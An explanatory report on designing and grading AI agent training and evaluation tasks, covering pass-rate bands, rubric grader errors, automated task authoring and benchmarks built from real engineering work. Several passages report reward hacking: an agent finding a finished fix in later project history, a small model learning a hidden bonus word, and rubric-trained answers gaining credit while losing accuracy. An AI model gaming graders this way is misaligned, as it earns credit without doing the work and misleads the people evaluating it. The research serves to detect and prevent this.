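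Success can be misleading too. The program that checks Sarah's booking would also pass an assistant that booked her a facial she never asked for. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most concerned about this sort of problem, where a model earns credit without doing the task. In one of their examples, a coding agent looks up the finished fix in the project's later history.

A middling pass rate may make a model less likely to learn such tricks in training. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a very small model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas" and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of its texts after 38 training steps. This took 47 steps with a single rule that it always satisfied, and 77 steps with seven rules and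 partial credit, where it could improve steadily. The hidden bonus was artificial, so the result may not carry over to larger models and more complicated tricks.

Twenty attempts also give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. A task that GPT-5-mini solves 30% of the time has about a 23% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%, which would put it in the wrong tier, and each revision adds another chance of this error. Reading the attempts takes longer than counting successes, but the author learns more from it. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a set of simulated applications for computer-using agents, uses graded attempts to separate the model's real failures, which become training data, from defects in the task or its grader, which need repair.

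An evaluation should use different thresholds. A valid task that no model can solve yet is worth keeping because it leaves room to measure progress. Choosing tasks by one model's pass rate also makes that model's score meaningless in comparisons. GPT-5-mini scored 20% on the last spa task because the synthesizer adjusted the task until it did, so that score is not comparable with GLM-5.1's 22%.

According to Barber and Denain, a training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000. They cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a broken task can waste more than its purchase price.

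### When the checker is a rubric

Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, counts tool use among the easy cases because a program can compare the final database with the expected one. Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, contrasts this with writing a report or handling a refund, which often have no single best answer. A model with a rubric usually checks such tasks.

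*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubric graders give undeserved credit by comparing their verdicts on individual criteria with the majority verdict of three leading models. About 4% of GPT-5's verdicts wrongly gave credit on both medical and science questions. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 10% on medical questions and 20% on science questions. For the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, they were 37% and 31%.

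Errors like these undermine the labs' minimum pass rate. Suppose a task is impossible and a grader wrongly accepts 4% of attempts. If its errors are independent, it has a 93% chance of accepting at least one of 64 attempts, and the measured pass rate will average 4%, above the required 2% or 3%. A grader that has to approve several criteria will make this mistake less often. Even so, the grader must wrongly accept far fewer than 4% of attempts for a few successes to be evidence that a task is solvable.

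A more accurate grader can't make up for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model using a grader that agreed with the three leading models on 92% of criteria. Those three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Both comparisons used models as judges, so neither result is certain, but the reversal suggests that the rubrics omitted qualities that affected the same judges' preferences. A generator that derives new rubrics from such a rubric would probably omit those qualities too.

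### One new task for each of 24 originals

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write acceptable new tasks from existing ones. It used 24 original tasks from three public benchmarks, which cover command-line work, scientific computing and office workflows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the target model that the new tasks are meant to improve, attempted each original six times. A second model, the author, then received the original and the records of those attempts, and had 45 minutes to write one new task with its own grader. The author therefore started from a trusted task and grader, but had no named axes of variation.

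The target attempts the new task six times and must solve it at least once and at most four times. The minimum also serves as a check on solvability, because the target doesn't have the author's solution. A judge, Claude Opus 5, then looks for eight defects, any of which reduces the score to zero:

1. The grader checks that an answer exists or has the right form, but not that it is correct.
2. A solver can get the answer without doing the task, for example from a file that comes with it.
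3. Nothing can pass the grader.
4. The task is the original with its surface swapped.
5. The author copied the task or its answer from somewhere else.
6. The author called a model other than the target.
7. The author delivered no task, an incomplete one, or more than one.
8. The task duplicates another one from the same run.

The fourth defect matters most because the easiest way to write a new task is to change the names and numbers in an old one, which test-makers call incidentals. Luo and colleagues still allow the new task to pose the same kind of problem and depend on the same decision.

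A program first lists every difference between the original task's instructions and the new task's. The new task fails automatically if every difference is a renaming, if the grader is the same except for names, or if a file in the reference solution is identical. Otherwise, the judge checks whether someone who had solved the original would have anything new to work out.

The automatic rule was needed because an earlier judge had been too lenient. It passed tasks whose instructions differed from the original's by only ten swapped nouns, on the grounds that they still required working out something materially different. Luo and colleagues later found that six of eight such tasks shared 74% to 94% of the original's words in the same order.

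Word overlap alone, however, is a poor guide to whether a task is new. GLM-5.3 turned a task about comparing departmental budgets into one about collecting debts, with new rules for dates, limits and credit notes. The two sets of instructions share 62% of their words in order, but most of those words come from standard passages in every task from that benchmark.

### Covering the target's weak points

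A new task should also be difficult for the target in the same ways as the original. Before the author starts, Claude Opus 5 reads the target's attempts at the original and lists behaviours that another task could provoke. One such behaviour is trusting the newer of two conflicting sources without checking for a statement that it replaces the other. "Confused one exemption date" would be too specific to list. The 24 lists contain 125 behaviours: 86 failures, 20 mistakes from which the target recovered, and 19 correct decisions that it could easily have got wrong.

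The author never sees this list. For each behaviour, the judge has to find a moment in the target's attempts at the new task when it faced the decision in question. The target doesn't have to make the mistake again. If the list has N behaviours and the new task covers c of them, its coverage is

min(1, c / ⌈0.6N⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five behaviours on the list, three are enough for full marks. Luo and colleagues don't ask for all five because, in an early run, every task that covered the whole list also turned out to be a copy of the original.

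One successful case started from a request to find a customer's urgent email and post a summary to a chat channel. The target had solved this task in all six attempts, so it had nothing left to learn from the task. Kimi K3 replaced it with a handover between shifts, in which the target must read a series of alerts and report only the critical incidents that are still open. The new task uses the same tools and simulated workplace, but the target must now decide which of several emails about an incident to rely on. It solved the new task in two of six attempts, even though the instructions state that the latest update takes precedence.

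### Results by author

Five models wrote two tasks for each original, or 48 each. In the table, "in band" means that the target solved the task between one and four times in six, and coverage is the average for tasks that met both conditions:

| Author | In band | Share of those without a defect | Coverage | Overall score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
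| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

The ranking is not very informative, because each model produced only 5 to 10 usable tasks out of 48, and even the gap between 5 and 10 is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues also found that the ranking changed completely from one benchmark to another and concluded that the models have different strengths. But each model wrote only 16 tasks per benchmark, so chance alone could explain the changes.

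All five authors struggled to write tasks of the right difficulty, and at least 75% of each author's tasks fell outside the band. Judging tasks by six attempts may exclude some useful ones. For example, a task that the target solves 5% of the time would meet the labs' minimum, but the target would fail all six attempts 74% of the time.

The authors' working records suggest why they missed the band. Some ran the target once, made one large change and delivered the result without retesting it. Some added a condition that made the task hard, then explained it in the instructions to be fair to the solver, which made the task easy. Others mistook a gap in the original instructions for a defect and filled it, although working out what to do was the hard part, as it is in the director's memo.

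The author models differed most clearly in how many of their in-band tasks had no defect, with 5 of 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 35 of 37 for the other four combined. Luo and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a pass rate near the original's is to stay close to the original, which risks a surface swap. Moving further away avoids that risk but can lose the structure that provoked the target's mistakes. The best compromise they saw was to keep the setting and tools and add a constraint that the original lacked. General-Agent's synthesizer does much the same from one tier to the next. But when AutoDataBench's author models raised difficulty by adding steps or tightening tolerances rather than requiring harder judgement, the new tasks provoked none of the listed behaviours.

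With more time (180 minutes per task), Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and its usable tasks rose from 9 to about 29 out of 48. It also ran at its highest reasoning setting this time, so the extra minutes may not explain all of the improvement. The cost per usable task hardly changed, at $12.62.

All these costs are far below the $200 to $2,000 that labs pay, but they cover only the author's use of its model, not the target's attempts, the judge, or the work of the people who wrote the 24 originals.

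### New tasks without an original

An earlier system did not have to keep its new tasks close to an original. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had GPT-4o invent tasks to explore its own abilities, starting from trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. For each task, GPT-4o wrote the instructions and either a checking program or a request for a model to judge the answer. It then compared the task with the most similar earlier ones and kept it only if it seemed "interestingly new". After 5,000 rounds, GPT-4o had kept 1,330 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to legal interpretation.

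People recruited online considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, but this doesn't establish that the grader was right, because they were judging whether the instructions matched the task's description and the ability it was meant to test. When they judged the answers, they agreed with the automatic grader fairly well overall (an F1 score of 0.86), but less on tasks they rated very difficult. The grader was also slightly too generous. The people may have been wrong on the hardest tasks too, since they weren't selected for expertise in cryptography or law. The verdicts are therefore least dependable on the tasks that would best separate strong models.

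The choice of generator also affected which tasks counted as new. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, the same procedure kept 2,873 tasks, many of them more abstract, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. These tasks are good for discovering unexpected abilities, but most of them, though new, would be of no use to someone testing whether a model can advise on a business trial.

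### How much novelty a task space allows

With named axes, an author can tell how many new problems to expect. The axes for the director's memo allow 72 tasks, but the subject of the trial and the form of the results are surface axes. The other three axes have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of values, and the canonical task uses one of them. By the AutoDataBench judge's standard, the other 71 tasks therefore contain at most 11 new problems, and adding more memos that differ only in subject or form of results would not raise that number.

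Surface variants are still useful in an evaluation. An author who wants to know whether a model gives worse advice when the results arrive as an email thread needs two tasks that differ only in that format. AutoDataBench rejects such pairs, which add little for training or for covering more of an analyst's job.

To go beyond the 11, the author has to add a value or an axis. For example, the new form might bring in more customers but also more cancellations. A generator could easily invent this case with plausible results, and it would give a solver something new to work out. But the canonical grader has no criterion for weighing sign-ups against cancellations, and the director never said which matters more. The generator could write its own criterion and adjust the figures until a model passed half the time, but that pass rate would not show whether the director agreed with the criterion.

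## Tasks taken from finished work rather than varied from an example

An evaluator can collect jobs that people have already done instead of varying one job along named axes. If the company had really run a trial that brought in both more customers and more cancellations, the analyst who wrote the memo would have had to find out what the director wanted, and nobody would need to invent a rule for weighing the two. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for this approach in software engineering.

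### Why benchmarks contain so little fuzzy work

According to the post, fuzzy tasks are expensive to grade, so people leave them out of benchmarks such as HCAST, a suite of software tasks that METR uses. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as self-contained and well-specified, which keeps them fair to both models and people. It adds that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the code. The post argues that long projects contain more fuzzy work than short ones, so benchmarks misrepresent long projects most. Models also tend to do better on tasks where they can check their own progress, partly because such tasks are good for training. If so, a benchmark made of clear tasks will overstate what models can do on long projects.

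Suppose half of all week-long projects are fuzzy, but only a tenth of the week-long tasks in a benchmark are. A model that succeeds on 80% of clear tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones would score 75% on the benchmark and 55% on real projects. If it did equally well on both, the mix wouldn't matter. The argument therefore depends on models doing worse on fuzzy tasks than on clear ones of the same length, and the post's evidence for this is mainly anecdotal.

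Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to write an evaluation from scratch, though writing variants of a trusted task is easier. The result also isn't a clean test of the argument, because designing an evaluation may be harder than a coding task for reasons unrelated to grading.

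### From a finished job to a graded task

The post proposes that engineers produce fuzzy tasks as a by-product of their ordinary work:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down the broad intent.
2. The engineer does the work and saves the result.
3. A model expands the rough intent into a specification that an agent could carry out, and drafts grading conditions for a judge model.
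4. The engineer, who has just done the work, checks that the conditions are sensible.
5. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point, and the judge model or the engineer grades the attempt.

This provides a trusted task and a grader that a person has checked, but no axes and no variants.

The third step is the most delicate. Suppose the engineer writes "The search page is too slow", and two days later has found a database query that runs hundreds of times and replaced it with a single query. If the model's specification mentions the repeated query, it gives the agent the diagnosis, which was most of the work. If it requires results within 200 milliseconds, the agent still has to find the cause, but the engineer never set that target. Adding detail to the specification removes more of the fuzziness that the post proposes to measure.

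The post suggests that the engineer grade an attempt by asking whether the agent's result could replace their own. According to the post, most people should be able to decide this in less than 5% of the time they spent on the task. It also suggests that the total cost of grading a task, over its whole life, should stay close to the cost of having a person do the task once. At 5% each, 20 gradings would reach that limit. For a 40-hour job, that means 20 gradings of two hours each.

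An evaluation can easily need more than twenty gradings. Seven models with five attempts each would need 35, which is 1.75 times the effort of the original job. Clear failures are quicker to grade than borderline attempts, which lowers the total. But the 5% figure assumes that the engineer still remembers the work, and someone who grades next year's model may have forgotten it or left the company. A judge model avoids this problem, but its verdicts have to match the engineer's.

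This procedure is still a proposal. The people who proposed it said in May 2026 that they had been experimenting with it, but they gave no results and had posted none on LessWrong by June. Cursor, a coding software company, already uses a similar approach for its internal benchmark, CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The company says CursorBench distinguishes between models better than public benchmarks do.

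### What tests miss

METR had earlier compared test-based grading with a person's overall judgement. For METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, its staff took 18 completed requests for changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same changes, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 requests and found none fit to merge, meaning that a project could accept it without substantial further work. Every attempt had at least three of these five kinds of fault:

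| Fault | Among 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

One request was for a function that extracts part of a string without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the human version, but it repeated work done by an existing function and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes. The average estimate for the four attempts that passed the tests was 26 minutes.

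This comparison addresses the undersampling argument more directly than the newer results on judgement, because the tasks stay the same and only the grading changes. But it rests on very few attempts. If half of all passing attempts were fit to merge, there would still be a 6% chance that a sample of four contained none. METR also notes that these are mature projects with unusually high standards, and that better instructions to the agent might have closed some of the gap.

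METR (2026) repeated the exercise in March on a larger scale. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the models' pass rates on the tests.

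Without the correction, the gap is much larger, at 35 points, which implies an average pass rate of about 58% on the tests and an acceptance rate of about 23%. Because there were only 47 human patches, the 68% has a margin of about 13 points either way. Across that range, the corrected gap runs from 16 to 30 points. The gap is real, but its size depends on how strict the maintainers were. METR found only weak evidence that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than on the tests.

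The newest model in that comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested later models against rubrics that maintainers wrote from their own standards. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails one scores zero. In one task, the agent had to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 often sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. This would pass a test of the output, because the printed text is the same. But if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made sending the whole warning through the function a blocker.

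To check each rubric, its author writes four solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%. The author also tries to get a lazy or dishonest solution passed and a valid but unusual one rejected. The second version of the benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), adds criteria for what a careful engineer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

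### Tasks that engineers write for code they know

The tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) are realistic, but most are not taken from finished work. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 new requests for code they knew well, each with its own solution and grader. The rules forbid using a bug that someone has already fixed in public, because a model might have seen the answer. (METR had to discard several attempts in its 2025 comparison because the agent had found the human solution online.) The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

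The authors' instructions allow four sources of difficulty:

- the solver has to combine information from several parts of the code;
- the task involves a real trade-off, as when more speed would cost something that the request says to keep;
- the project has conventions that nobody wrote down but that a solver can discover;
- an early decision affects the later steps.

They rule out four others. The task would be unfair if a necessary fact appeared nowhere in the code, or if only one design were acceptable and the request gave no sign of it. It would be too easy if one file gave the whole answer away, or if the agent could read the grader or a solution.

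These rules permit only some of the fuzziness in the director's memo. If nothing in the files shows what the director cares about, the memo depends on a missing fact. An author could fix this by adding last year's email exchange about a similar trial, which would let the analyst discover the director's preference.

Vrdoljak and colleagues encourage task authors to combine two kinds of work, such as performance with error handling or migration with backwards compatibility, because a task with only one is usually too easy. This resembles choosing values on two substantive axes, but task authors don't have to cover any particular set of combinations.

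Each grader has criteria whose weights add up to 1. Before anyone can use a task, its reference solution has to score exactly 1, and both the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment have to fail every criterion and score 0. A rule such as "the project's own tests still pass" can't be a weighted criterion by itself, because the untouched code would satisfy it. Some tasks therefore have gates, which earn no credit but set the score to 0 if the agent fails them. Failing a blocker carries a smaller penalty here than in FrontierCode. For example, a change that would otherwise earn 0.85 might get 0.60.

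Many authors also supplied extra patches to test the grader. Of the 100 tasks, 35 have a different valid solution that must pass, 30 have a dishonest one that must fail, and 42 have a lazy one that must score low. These checks address faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, but 65 of the graders have not been tested on any correct solution other than the author's own.

Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, and the other four models scored between 32% and 40%. On 80 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five attempts. Because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current models, the scores probably understate how well these models handle ordinary requests.

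The grading also leaves out much of what concerned METR's reviewers. The standard in the authoring brief is whether a maintainer would merge the change, but criteria that need a judge model make up only 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. Programs check almost everything else. They can catch a formatting fault or a broken test, but are much less able to detect clumsy design or poor documentation.

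The results do help with the problem of the 20 gradings. For Opus 5.5, the 95% margin of error is 4.7 points, mostly from the choice of tasks. Judging by the variation between attempts that Vrdoljak and colleagues report, one attempt per task instead of five would widen it only to about 5 or 6 points. Someone who grades by hand could therefore use the 20 gradings on one attempt from each of 20 models, if there are enough tasks.

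### Realism, rare cases, cost and control

Tasks taken from finished work are more realistic than generated ones, but they are not always fair. OpenAI says many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro arise because the original requests were part of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Without those exchanges, the description, code and tests may not match. *DeliverBench* (2026) addresses this problem in projects that took lawyers, bankers and other professionals weeks or months. Experts help to rebuild each project in stages, then check whether a solver could complete each stage from the materials available at that point. If the records don't support something the rubric relies on, the experts must repair or drop the task.

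A collection of finished work can include cases nobody would have thought to name as an axis, but it is a slow way to find a particular rare one. Suppose a logging error affects one trial in 50. A collection of 50 finished trials would have a 36% chance of including no affected trial, and an author who wanted ten examples would need about 500 trials. With "fault in the data" as an axis, a generator could write all ten from one memo. Finished work also leaves out the jobs people abandoned, which may have been the hardest.

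The post makes a good argument about cost, because the company needs the engineer's work anyway and pays extra only for the saved copies and the checking. That extra can still be large. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. In 80% of the tasks in its second version, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. *FinProBench* (2026) covers 1,723 finished documents from financial professionals, but its first test set contains only 20 tasks. A shared grader may save some of this work. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), six financial tasks share each rubric, and 20 of these groups took about 1,200 hours, or ten hours per task. This can't be compared closely with FrontierCode, however, because financial cases and software changes are too different.

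The clearest advantage of variants is that the author controls what differs between tasks. On 14 of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by at least 40 points, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. But these tasks differ in programming language, project, size and kind of work, so one can't tell from the scores what favours either model. To test whether short requests are the reason, an author could take one task and change only how much the request explains.

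### A finished job as the canonical task

The two routes can be combined, because a finished job supplies most of what a canonical task needs: real materials, a result that someone used, and a person who knows why the result was good. The analyst who wrote the sign-up memo could check the grader and then name the axes. They could also explain what would have changed their advice, which a generator can't learn from the memo alone. For example, they might say they would have recommended stopping if another week had cost more than the likely gain. Their answer also indicates how the grader has to change.

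In *FinEvo-Bench*, two experts build each rubric, and one of them applies it to all six tasks in the group before the experiment starts, looking for steps the rubric omits and for conflicts with the files. An author with a canonical memo could test a rubric the same way on one variant for each value of a substantive axis.

Whether variants are worth the time depends on how closely their results follow the original's. Suppose turning a finished job into a task takes 40 hours and checking a variant takes one. In 400 hours, an author could prepare ten finished jobs, or eight jobs with ten variants each. If results from the same job have a correlation of 0.5, the second set's 88 tasks give about as much precision as 15 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, they give about as much as nine, fewer than the ten jobs alone. The two plans are equally precise at a correlation of about 0.78. This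 comparison considers only precision, so an author who needs to isolate one feature might want the variants anyway.

### Strategy documents and exploratory research

*Benchmarking Real Work* concedes that its procedure won't cover the fuzziest tasks, such as strategy documents and exploratory research. Such work is hard to grade even for the person who did it. An engineer can usually tell whether the search page is faster, but someone who has just written a company's strategy doesn't yet know whether it will succeed. Other experts may not agree about it either, as the ratings in TASTE showed.

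The post partly answers this by placing the fuzzy work inside a larger task with a clearer result. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to decide what to try first and how to divide its time, even if the grader looks only at the outcome. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) has tasks of this general kind. It deletes a research paper's contribution from the published code, and the agent has to rebuild it so that it outperforms the original on workloads the agent hasn't seen. A program can grade the result, although choosing an approach takes judgement.

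A good result doesn't prove that the agent judged well, since with enough computing power it could try many poor ideas until one worked. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have chosen well but made a programming mistake. This approach also needs an outcome that is measurable within a reasonable time, and most strategy documents have none. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to extend their method to management consulting, where they will have to grade advice whose results may take years to appear.
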